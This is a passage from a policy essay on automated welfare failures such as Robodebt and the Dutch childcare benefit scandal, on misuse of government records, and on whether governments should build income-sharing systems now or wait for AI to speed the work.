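Under Robodebt, Centrelink dropped that step. If a person did not reply or had no old payslips, its software spread the year's pay evenly over the period of the job. Suppose a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for 16 fortnights, then becomes a student and earns A$200 a fortnight from the same employer for the other 10. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If she claimed a student benefit for the last 10 fortnights and correctly reported A$200 each time, the software would calculate that she had under-reported her pay by A$800 a fortnight. Such cases were common. Peter Whiteford's analysis of official data, described in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, found that earnings varied for almost all recipients who had any.

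Centrelink also claimed that Deanna Amato owed A$3,215, and wrote to an address she had left almost three years earlier. She learned of the claim when the government took her tax refund of more than A$1,700. After she sued, officials got her payslips from her employers and found that Centrelink had overpaid her by A$1.48.

Without the employer check, Centrelink could identify about 20,000 possible debts a week instead of 20,000 a year. The system ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). In that time the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

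An ombudsman's investigation and Senate inquiries led to small changes, but Centrelink kept averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members rejected the method in many cases. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed but left everyone else's debts in place. Only 1.1 per cent of debts got a formal internal review, and some reviewers used averaging again.

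Even going to court did not work at first. Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt of A$3,725 in February 2019. Centrelink cut it to A$603 within a week and later to nothing, and the government then argued that the court had nothing left to decide. Amato's lawyers filed a second case. Two weeks before the hearing, Centrelink told staff to stop raising debts based only on averaging. The following week, the government conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful.

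The government cancelled the averaged debts in 2020, and the prime minister apologised, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts. The government paid about A$112 million in compensation in 2022. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. Those who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

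Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025) puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include debts the government cancelled without collecting them. Refunds of A$751 million and the two rounds of compensation come to about A$1.3 billion, before legal and administrative costs.

### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

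The Dutch tax office paid childcare benefit in advance and checked claims afterwards. For years it applied the law so strictly that parents who could not document a small part of their costs lost the whole year's benefit. A family that received €10,000 but could not prove it had paid its own €500 share could have to repay all €10,000. Officials also treated hundreds of parents as suspects because they used the same childminding agency, and refused affordable repayment plans to parents they accused of deliberate abuse.

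Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that helped decide whom to check by scoring applications on their risk of being inaccurate. One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" (DutchNews.nl, 2021), so an honest parent could be more likely to face an investigation because they were a foreigner. An official then reviewed the high-scoring applications but could not see why they had scored high.

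Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the tax office's all-or-nothing rule. Journalists, a lawyer for some of the parents and two members of parliament kept pursuing the issue. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of parents in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

Just over 69,000 people applied for compensation, and officials had assessed all of them by the end of 2025, according to a letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Recognised victims received at least €30,000 and an average of €40,400. The government told the upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026), that it had paid more than €1.7 billion, which implies about 42,000 victims. Some parents are still claiming for further losses. The target for compensating everyone financially is the end of 2027, according to a document in Officiële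 Bekendmakingen, the official gazette.

### Checks that would have caught the errors

Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* quotes the Australian royal commission's finding that removing human intervention was "a key factor in the harm". But human review is not enough by itself, since the Dutch tax office had people reviewing the cases its model selected. Reviewers also need to see the evidence and the reason for the score, and to have the authority to overrule the software. In October 2026, Australia's ombudsman criticised an aged-care assessment tool whose results assessors cannot change even when they think them clinically wrong, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*.

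Notice would have helped Amato only if it had reached her, so an office whose addresses may be years old should not treat silence as agreement. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended telling people in plain language when a decision is automated and publishing the rules behind it. It also recommended not collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows otherwise.

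The commission also wanted the tribunal to publish first-instance decisions with wider implications. Lawyers could then have seen that the agency kept losing cases over averaging. A stronger rule would require the agency either to appeal such a ruling or to apply it to everyone in the same position. This rule would probably have ended Robodebt years earlier, but it would not have helped Dutch parents while the highest court sided with the tax office.

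Checking random decisions and publishing the error rate can reveal mistakes even if nobody appeals. Each month, Centrelink could have picked 100 averaged debts at random and asked employers for the real fortnightly figures, as staff used to do. If 30 per cent of all the debts were wrong, the chance of finding fewer than 15 wrong ones in a sample would be less than one in a thousand. The body that the commission proposed to audit automated decisions could do these checks. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill requiring agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions (OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government is also planning its own rules.

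A flat payment to everyone would avoid Robodebt's error because nobody would have to calculate past earnings. Officials could still wrongly record someone as dead, or demand proof of identity that some people cannot give, as happened with India's fingerprint checks. They could limit the harm by continuing to pay while they investigate. Suppose an office paid $1,000 a month to 260 million adults and wrongly paid one in a thousand for two extra months. It would lose $520 million, or less than 0.02 per cent of a year's payments.

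### When officials use the records for something else

In early 2025 the US Social Security Administration gave staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, access to records covering most Americans. Two unions and a retirees' group sued. In March Ellen Hollander, a federal judge in Maryland, temporarily barred most of this access because the agency had not shown why the team needed so much personal information to look for fraud. She extended the ban in April, but the Supreme Court suspended it in June while the case continued.

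In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the court, disclosing that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. One of them had also signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to use voter rolls to challenge election results. The department had no evidence that Social Security data had reached the group, but the agency could not establish exactly what was on the server.

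Tax records have stronger legal protection. Congress restricted access to them in 1976, after President Nixon's staff had tried to use tax returns against his opponents. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to give immigration officers the addresses of some people under criminal investigation. A federal judge in Washington refused in May to block the agreement because, as written, it was lawful. The officers asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000 addresses. Another judge halted the sharing in November after seeing how officials had carried it out. In February 2026 the IRS admitted in court that it had improperly disclosed some people's information.

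The November order came three months after the IRS handed over the addresses, and a court can't undo a disclosure. For a payment register, limits built into the system would therefore be more useful than a right to sue later. Another agency could ask whether a person is eligible and receive only a yes or no, and an independent body could check a log of every request.

The law could let the payment office collect bank details from benefit and pension offices, which is one of the best ways to reach people, and still forbid it to share information for other purposes. Without that ban, people who fear the police or immigration officers may stay off the register, and the state would find it even harder to reach people who already have little contact with officials.

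A register also gives officials a way to cut people off. In April 2025, according to press reports, the Social Security Administration entered more than 6,000 living immigrants in its death records to push them to leave the country. Banks and employers use those records, so people listed in them can lose access to their accounts and wages. If most income came through the state, such an entry could leave someone without any money.

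### Cutting the office instead of the benefit

A government can weaken a programme by cutting the agency that runs it, without changing anyone's entitlement. The IRS workforce fell from about 102,000 in January 2025 to about 76,000 by June, according to the agency's taxpayer advocate. The tax inspector general found that about a quarter of the agents who audit tax returns had left. By then, Congress had cancelled about $42 billion of the nearly $80 billion in extra funding it had approved for the IRS in 2022. The Social Security Administration announced in February 2025 that it would cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000.

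The effect of the cuts on service is less clear than their size suggests. The 2025 tax filing season went well, but it was a poor test because many of the staff left only after it ended. At the Social Security Administration, the average wait on the national phone line fell from about 30 minutes in January 2025 to about 7 in September, according to its inspector general. That average counts callers who accept a callback as having waited zero minutes. The agency also moved about 1,000 staff from local offices to the phones, which may have lengthened waits elsewhere. This is harder to check because the agency removed several measures of waiting times from its website that summer.

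Staff cuts could matter more in a crisis. An agency that had just lost thousands of experienced staff would need many more people to find everyone missing from a payment list.

Social Security pensions go out without a yearly vote, but Congress decides every year how much the agency can spend on running them. A new programme's administrative budget could instead be a fixed share of what it pays out. At 1 per cent, a programme paying $340 billion a year would have $3.4 billion for staff and computers. But an elected government would find it harder to reform a wasteful office.

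### What has protected benefits from cuts

In 1941 Luther Gulick, an adviser on public administration, complained to President Roosevelt that payroll taxes for Social Security fell on workers during a depression. Roosevelt replied that the economics did not matter. He said workers who had paid in would feel entitled to their pensions, so "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program".

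Roosevelt was largely right about the politics of funding pensions through workers' contributions, but contributions give workers less legal protection than many assume. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled that they do not create a contractual right to a pension. Congress raised the pension age in 1983, but phased the change in so slowly that it did not begin to affect new pensioners until the 2000s. A programme for people who never find paid work could not copy Roosevelt's method, because they would have no wages to contribute from.

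Pierson's *Dismantling the Welfare State?* found that Reagan and Thatcher set out to shrink the welfare state but left most of it intact. They had more success when the losses were hard to see or the people affected were poorly organised. Programmes for the poor did not consistently fare worse than universal ones. Thatcher's government froze Britain's child benefit, which almost every family received, for three years from 1988. Alaska's dividend, which goes to almost every resident, has also been cut.

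One of Thatcher's most effective cuts changed the formula for raising the basic state pension. From 1980 the pension rose only with prices, whereas before it had risen with earnings whenever they grew faster. Payments kept their buying power, so pensioners had little to protest about in any one year. Yet over the following decades the pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth.

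Fast growth would make the same change far more damaging. If average incomes rise 2 per cent a year faster than prices, a payment linked to prices loses a third of its value relative to those incomes in 20 years. If the gap is 10 per cent a year, it loses more than 60 per cent in ten years and 85 per cent in 20. Recipients could still buy what they bought at the start, but they would fall far behind everyone whose income came from capital.

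### If the state no longer needs workers

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments would have less reason to support people if AI did the work and AI companies supplied the revenue. States invest in schools, health and safety nets partly because healthy, educated workers produce more and pay more tax. Workers can also strike, and rulers have needed them as soldiers and officials. Without that dependence, a government could neglect its citizens without becoming poorer. A country that taxed its AI companies to pay a basic income might fall behind countries that did not. If they are right, people should secure their share of income while they can still withhold work that governments need.

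Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from states that depend on oil revenue. They cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog find that credible threats of revolt pushed rulers such as Oman's to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

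Norway also lives partly on oil and treats its citizens well. Drago and Laine attribute this to its strong democracy and capable civil service, which it had before it found oil. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. This is more encouraging for rich democracies than the book's title suggests, though an oil state still needs people to run its army and offices, and a state with transformative AI might not.

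Trammell and Ho reply that developed countries already support people who do not work and could continue to do so indefinitely. Rich people pay tax today partly because other rich people's taxes fund a legal system that punishes evasion, and that arrangement could survive automation. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that redistribution should get easier while democracy lasts, because the state would no longer need to reward hard work. It also warns that capital could move abroad more easily and that robotic armies could help a ruling elite suppress revolts.

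Pensioners, the largest group Trammell and Ho mention, are weaker evidence than they seem because most have worked, and today's workers expect to need pensions themselves. People disabled from childhood are a better test, because many never earn much and still receive support. But they are a small minority supported by a working majority. Under full automation, a few owners would be paying for nearly everyone. The recipients could easily outvote the owners if votes still decided policy, but otherwise the owners would have a strong reason to stop paying.

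The history of social insurance supports parts of both arguments. Bismarck's government banned socialist organisations in 1878 and introduced sickness insurance five years later, hoping to draw workers away from them. The Social Democrats still won almost a fifth of the vote in 1890, more than any other party. In Britain, the poor health of army recruits during the Boer War strengthened the case for social reform. Elites in both countries were responding partly to people whose labour, military service or anger they could not ignore.

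But the British pensions of 1909 went to people over 70, whom few employers or armies needed. In the United States, Francis Townsend, a retired doctor, proposed in 1933 that the government pay $200 a month to everyone over 60 who gave up work. About 2 million people joined clubs supporting the plan, and their pressure helped persuade Congress to do something for the old. They organised without a workplace or the power to strike, but they could vote. This supports Trammell and Ho, although most American voters still worked then, and many of them had parents to support.

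A law passed now to guarantee people a share of income would help most if citizens later lost some of their political power but not all of it. Citizens who kept their power could pass the law later, and a government could ignore it if they had none left. If their power only weakened, a right that only a large majority can repeal could survive several hostile parliaments.

Ownership might last longer than a cash benefit because shareholders receive their dividends wherever a company moves, as Trammell and Ho note. Liu adds in *Beyond Redistribution* that a basic income alone would leave the same few owners in control of technology. But shares still depend on courts to enforce them and on limits that stop poor people selling them too cheaply. A constitution could guarantee everyone an equal share of whatever income the state distributes, without fixing the amount or the tax that pays for it.

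## Judging how much time AI itself could save

The register, the payment system and the safeguards all depend on software, and AI agents can now finish programming tasks that used to take skilled people days. So a government might do better to wait until it knows what kind of scheme it needs and then have AI build it quickly.

### The case for waiting

A system built in 2027 might be out of date before anyone needed it, and the government would have to maintain it until then. Better AI could also improve the design, for example by testing a draft benefit formula on millions of simulated households before parliament voted on it. And if AI became good enough to replace most office workers, it could presumably do much of the work of programmers and benefits clerks. In the earlier American example, finding 10.4 million people missing from the payment list would take about 19,000 officials three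 months. AI agents could match records and write letters for many of those people at once.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, argues that it makes sense to leave some problems to later AI. For example, if AI will soon speed up drug discovery, extra effort on finding drugs by hand has limited value, because it helps only until the AI arrives. The paper makes exceptions where a problem may arrive before the AI that could handle it, where the chance to solve it may pass early, or where the work may involve delays that AI can't do much about, such as negotiating a new institution.

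Sharing income could fall under all of these exceptions. AI might displace many call-centre workers before anyone would trust it to build a national payment system. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that rivals can agree to share gains more easily while none of them knows who will win, so AI companies might accept a tax or pledge shares more readily now than after one of them has pulled far ahead.

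### How much of the work is software

To set up a scheme, a government has to pass a law, write detailed rules and sign contracts, develop software, and then collect data and enrol people. It also needs public trust throughout, because without it legislators delay the law and people put off enrolling.

Suppose the four stages take nine months each, one after another, for a total of 36 months. If AI cuts the software time by 80 per cent, the saving is:

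36 months × 0.25 × 0.8 = 7.2 months

Even with an 80 per cent cut in the time spent on software, the project still takes 28.8 months, and instant software would save only nine. If officials collected people's details while the programmers worked, the project would take 27 months, and faster software would save nothing because the data would not be ready any sooner. But if software took up half of the 36 months, the same 80 per cent cut would save 14.4 months. The value of waiting therefore depends on which tasks delay real projects.

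### HealthCare.gov

The Affordable Care Act became law in March 2010. HealthCare.gov, the federal website where people could buy insurance under the act, opened 42 months later, on 1 October 2013, and immediately had outages and errors. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, 2017) found that staff and contractors had the site working for large numbers of users within two months. By the end of the first enrolment period, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan.

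The inspectors interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors, and concluded that the most critical failure was a lack of clear leadership. Officials had also spent so long on policy that they left too little time to build the site, and they ignored warnings as the deadline approached. HHS OIG's *Federal Marketplace Inadequacies in Contract Planning and Procurement* counts 60 contracts with 33 companies.

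Faster programming would have made the late policy decisions less damaging, but it would not have given the project a leader or made managers listen to bad news. The software was also harder to build than it looks from the two-month rescue, which needed no AI. The rescue team was repairing an existing site, and the automated system for managing its finances was still unfinished in early 2016.

### Universal Credit

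Britain's Universal Credit, which merged six means-tested benefits into one monthly payment, had problems for longer. The government announced it in November 2010 as "an IT development of moderate scale" (Timmins 2026, *From disaster to completion*). It promised to take the first claims in October 2013 and move all 8 million households over by October 2017.

Programmers started work at once, but parliament did not pass the law until March 2012 or the detailed regulations until March 2013. By February 2013 the project was in such trouble that officials almost completely restarted it. That September the National Audit Office traced many of the problems to the lack of a detailed view of how the benefit was supposed to work. It also blamed a "fortress" mentality and a culture of reporting good news. The department could not explain to the auditors how it had chosen October 2013 for the launch.

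A team inside government built a new version, which opened in November 2014 with 24 claimants and more than 100 people overseeing them. It reached every jobcentre by the end of 2018, but most people on the old benefits still had to move to it. Under pressure from parliament, the government accepted a limit of 10,000 transfers in 2019, which stayed in place until July 2022. The pandemic paused development, and in late 2022 ministers postponed the transfer of many sick and disabled claimants because the delay would save about £1 billion on paper.

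The government closed two of the six old benefits in April 2025 and two more on 31 March 2026 (Markson, *Universal Credit migration deadline extended as transition nears end*, 2026). The ministerial statement *Legacy Benefits* (Timms, 2026) set 30 June as the closing date for the last two, with extra time for people who needed someone to manage their claim for them. By the end of March, only 1,131 of the 2.35 million people told to move were still in the process (Department for Work and Pensions, *Completing the move to Universal Credit*). The transfer was therefore almost complete, nearly eight and a half years late. The department estimated the total cost at £2.9 billion (National Audit Office, *Progress in implementing Universal Credit*, 2024).

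| Stage | Dates | Months | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and detailed rules | November 2010 to March 2013 | 28 | Reconciling the rules of six benefits |
| New software, offered at every jobcentre | March 2013 to December 2018 | 69 | Failed first version, cautious testing, policy changes |
| Moving people from the old benefits | December 2018 to March 2026 | 87 | Limit on transfers, pandemic, spending decisions |

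If AI had cut the middle stage by 80 per cent, it would have saved 55 months, but the transfer would still have ended in August 2021, almost four years late.

The 55-month figure is also optimistic, because the middle stage included much testing on real claimants. The new version took three years to reach the first quarter of jobcentres and nine months to reach the rest. When people are paid monthly, a mistake in someone's third payment takes months to appear. AI could simulate years of payments overnight and find wrong sums, but it would have been less likely to predict the evictions that followed when tenants had to pay rent in advance but waited weeks for their first benefit payment.

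AI might have helped most before 2013, by letting ministers test a working model of the benefit while they were still debating the law and see which rules were missing. They would still have had to decide what those rules should be.

Universal Credit is a poor guide to how long a flat payment would take, because a flat payment would need far fewer rules, but it is a better guide to enrolment. According to the department's figures, 360,030 of the people told to move, or 15 per cent, never claimed Universal Credit and lost their old benefits. The share was one in five among people on tax credits, one of the first large groups told to move, according to the National Audit Office's *One in five legacy benefit claimants not switching to Universal Credit*. The department had assumed that 3 per cent of households across all the old benefits would not claim. Some of these people may no longer have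 qualified or wanted the money, but faster software would not have led the others to claim.

The pandemic showed why it helps to have a modern system already running. On 20 March 2020 the government announced an extra £20 a week for people on Universal Credit, and began paying it 17 days later. People on the old benefits got no increase, because safely updating the systems that paid them would have taken many months. AI might now shorten that work, but a government that waits to modernise its systems is betting that AI can do so during an emergency.

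### What programmers have gained so far

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review). Developers reached the target in the tenth month, but other things changed over the same period, and the paper's main estimate of the gain from AI is 46 per cent.

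Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. People reviewed 68 per cent of changes, down from 89 per cent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, so less human checking does not seem to have caused problems for the company. A benefits office should be more careful, since an error like Robodebt's can go unnoticed for years without anyone reversing the code.

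AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022 but by 12 per cent in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. The company's oldest code dates from 2012, decades after the programs behind many American unemployment insurance systems. AI may therefore save more time on building a new system than on repairing an old one, although the newer projects also used more modern technology.

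Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* and found that the gains from AI tools shrank as code moved towards release. Developers who had adopted all the main kinds of AI tool made 180 per cent more commits (sets of code changes), but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software. People still had to review the code and decide what to release.

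Their model treats AI's output and human effort as poor substitutes, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two count equally in a single step, the formula is:

Output = (½ × AI work⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Starting with one unit of AI work and one unit of human work, doubling the AI work raises output by 21 per cent. Unlimited AI work raises it by only 26 per cent in total, because the amount of human work stays the same.

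The table shows how long the nine-month software stage in the earlier example would take with these gains, assuming that a team producing 30 per cent more each month finishes the same job in 1/1.3 of the time.

| Rise in output | Length of software stage | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (older code) | 8.0 months | 1.0 month |
| 30% (software releases) | 6.9 months | 2.1 months |
| 44% (newer code) | 6.3 months | 2.8 months |
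| 400% (needed for an 80% cut) | 1.8 months | 7.2 months |

An 80 per cent cut in time would require five times the output, far more than either study found for finished work. Neither study used data from after spring 2026, and newer models may do better. But the company in the first study gave its developers AI tools without spending limits, and many government departments would gain less from the same models. Demirer and colleagues did not cover software that organisations build for their own use, which includes most benefit systems. They also found that total use of new apps did not rise, but this matters less to a benefits office, which doesn't have to compete for users.

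### AI in benefits offices

Governments have so far used AI more to process claims than to replace the underlying systems. At a Century Foundation panel in June 2025, a New Hampshire official described eight planned uses of AI in unemployment insurance. One tool, then in testing, collects better information at the start of a claim, and another compiles records for appeals. The state intends the tools to help staff rather than replace them, and it stops its models from learning once they are in use so that their answers stay consistent with its policy. By July 2026, several states were using AI to process unemployment claims, court cases and permits, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026).

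The panel also discussed MIDAS, the automated fraud detection system that caused thousands of people in Michigan to lose their unemployment benefits about a decade earlier. AI can process a wrong decision as quickly as a right one, so a state that used it to handle a surge of claims would need more checking when it had the fewest staff to spare.

No government seems to have used AI to replace a whole national benefit system yet. In *COBOL still runs critical business systems because replacing the system is harder*, Nordqvist (2026) explains that public administrations still use programs in COBOL, an old business programming language, because decades of rules and data links have grown up around them. AI can translate the code, but someone still has to work out which of the old rules the law requires and which are accidents.

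Governments also have to be able to use AI when they need it. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* warns that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector and might adopt AI hastily in a crisis. It recommends simpler procurement, better data and teams of experts the government could call in at short notice. A government that planned to leave its software to AI would also have to prepare to use AI.

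### Which stages AI could shorten

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but they expect people and organisations to affect the pace more than AI's capabilities do. They also ask whether the delays can be reduced, for example whether clinical trials that hold up new drugs could be faster. A government could ask the same about each stage of a benefit scheme.

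AI already speeds up programming, and probably helps with testing and documentation. It could also shorten the contract stage, if procurement rules let a small team inside government do more of the work. Neil Couling, the official who ran Universal Credit from 2014, told Timmins that its second version benefited from having no contract, because outside suppliers have to negotiate even small changes. AI would make an in-house team more productive, but only if officials were allowed to use good models on sensitive data.

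If the law let agencies share records, AI could also speed up enrolment by matching names and addresses across several lists to find people who were missing. Someone would still have to visit people who had no documents or did not answer letters.

AI can draft a bill in an afternoon, but legislators still have to agree on who pays and who benefits. Trust also takes time, because AI can't give a system a track record in advance. Universal Credit's reputation recovered only after it had paid millions of new claimants during the pandemic.

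Faster software would help a public investment fund the least. AI might raise its returns, but the fund in the earlier example, with $200 billion going in each year, would need just over nine years to reach $6.8 trillion even if it earned 30 per cent annually.

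## Deciding what to build first

A government that tried to build everything at once would run short of skilled officials, and might fix a benefit formula or a tax that a later parliament needed to change. It can put the parts in order by asking the same questions about each one:

1. How long does it take to build?
2. Which other parts does it depend on?
3. How hard is the design to change later?
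4. Could the chance to build it pass?
5. Would it be worth having if transformative AI never came?

The reasons to start building a system early are that it takes a long time to build, that the chance to build it may pass, and that it is useful in everyday life. The main reason to wait is that an early design may be hard to change later. When one step depends on another, their lead times add up. If a register takes three years to build, and officials then need another year to collect bank details, the payment office is four years from being ready.

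### From AI's arrival to lost income

The deadline is the date when many people lose their income, which may come long after a laboratory builds an AI that could replace them. Firms first have to buy the AI, reorganise around it, and stop hiring or lay people off. Some households can then live on savings or unemployment benefit for a while. A part is late if:

Arrival date + lag < start date + lead time

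Suppose an AI that can do nearly all office work arrives at the end of 2027, and many people lose their income three years later, at the end of 2030. A three-year project that starts in January 2027 will finish with a year to spare. If it starts in January 2029, it will finish a year late. But if many people lose their income one year after the AI arrives instead of three, even the project that starts in January 2027 will finish a year late.

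The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the developer Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

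These forecasts have moved a lot in one year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member's middle estimate for AI that companies would keep over all their human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. As recently as August, the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as it now seems to be. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He argues that a plan has to be ready by then and still work if AI takes longer.

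Economists expect much slower effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, who on average gave a 14 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive by 2030 and robots can do nearly all industrial tasks. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall only from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 59.1 per cent in 2030. By 2050 it would be 55 per cent, with AI responsible for about half the drop, or 10 million jobs. The survey closed in February 2026, more than eight months before the latest update by Lifland and colleagues, so some of these economists may have changed their minds.

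The experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much of that dispute is about how long the effects would take. Some economists pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity much, and that power plants and data centres take years to build. The comparison with electricity may mislead, because people had to redesign factories to use it. An AI that could do all office work could do much of the work of installing itself, although managers would still decide whether to dismiss anyone.

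Kapoor and colleagues, who expect organisations to determine the pace of change, also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

### What the job figures show so far

American job figures show little sign of mass income loss. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs considers the wave of AI layoffs delayed and expects both hiring and firing to stay low for another year. Sceptics told Lichtenberg's magazine that bosses keep people for reasons largely unrelated to output. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026, even when they counted people who said they wanted a job but fell outside the official definition of unemployment.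 In October the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Hiring looks worse. Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes research that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The shortfall came from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

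So the lag is not over, and for most workers it may have barely begun. But these figures reflect models that firms had already adopted by 2026, so they are weak evidence about what would happen once an AI could do every office job.

### The chance of being late

Suppose a government estimates a 10 per cent chance that many people will lose their income within two years, and a 35 per cent chance within five. If the chance rises steadily between the two dates, it grows by 25 percentage points in three years, or about 8.3 points a year.

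A three-year project that starts now will finish in year three, with about an 18 per cent chance (10 + 8.3) of being late. If it starts in two years, it will finish in year five, and the chance of being late will rise by about 17 points to 35 per cent.

The table repeats the calculation with slower and faster odds, which are also assumed.

| Chance of mass income loss | Late if started now | Late if started in two years | Added by waiting |
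|---|---|---|---|
| 2% within two years, 14% within five | 6% | 14% | 8 points |
| 10% within two years, 35% within five | 18% | 35% | 17 points |
| 50% within two years, 80% within five | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

People who disagree strongly about how soon transformative AI will arrive can therefore still agree about when to start. The fastest forecast puts the odds of it arriving within two years at 25 times those in the slowest, but waiting adds only two and a half times as much risk under the fastest forecast as under the slowest. Someone who believes the fastest forecast should expect the project to be late whenever it starts. They would want a stopgap that could begin within weeks, such as a payment to everyone whose bank details the tax and benefits offices already have.

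The rule is to build now if:

Added chance of being late × harm of being late > extra cost of building early

The extra cost of building a system early includes running it until people need it, rebuilding it if the design proves wrong, and paying for it at all if the government would have learned not to build it by waiting. Anything useful the system does in the meantime reduces this cost.

Suppose a register costs $4 billion to build and $300 million a year to run, and there is a 30 per cent chance that two more years of information would show it to be unnecessary or badly designed. Building it two years early costs an extra (2 × $0.3 billion) + (0.3 × $4 billion) = $1.8 billion. With the middle odds, that is worth paying if being late would do more than about $10.8 billion of harm. In the earlier American example, 10.4 million people missing from the payment list would go without $10.4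 billion every month. If the harm equals the missing money, a delay of just over a month would justify starting now with the middle odds, and a delay of just over two months would with the slowest odds.

The harm may be smaller than the missing money, because the office can pay arrears later. It may also be larger, because arrears do not undo an eviction. Starting later also makes any delay longer. If the chance in the middle row rises evenly from zero today, the average delay, including outcomes with no delay, is about three months for a project that starts now and nine months for one that starts in two years.

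The same calculation can also count against building. If the register had a 90 per cent chance of being unnecessary or wrong, the extra cost would rise to $4.2 billion and the break-even harm to about $25 billion. The case for building is weaker still for a benefit that people have planned their retirement around, because replacing it costs far more than replacing the software.

### Waiting, starting small or legislating a trigger

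Dynan and colleagues see an important advantage in waiting: a government could aim its policies at the problems AI actually causes. But officials need time to collect and understand data, and politicians need more time to agree. After the "China shock", when many American factory workers lost their jobs to competition from Chinese imports, much of the policy debate began only once the damage was entrenched. If AI's gains went mainly to owners of capital, waiting might also let those owners become powerful enough to block a response.

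A government could instead start small. Dynan and colleagues suggest a limited, modernised version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Expanding an existing programme would be easier than launching one in a crisis. They think the cost of being wrong might not be large, because trade and technology will keep displacing workers anyway, but they did not estimate that cost.

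Winter and Bullock make a similar argument about regulating AI in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to build expertise, reporting channels and legal powers now, but to hold back heavy rules until such rules are clearly needed. They reason that institutions take so long to build that a government waiting for certainty may run out of time.

Winter and Bullock's distinction between capacity and rules works fairly well for sharing income. A register and good reporting of capital income are capacity that many different policies could use, while benefit formulas and tax rates are rules that can wait. But Winter and Bullock expect their proposals to have few downsides beyond the expense to taxpayers, whereas officials could misuse a register, so legal limits on its use have to be ready when the register is.

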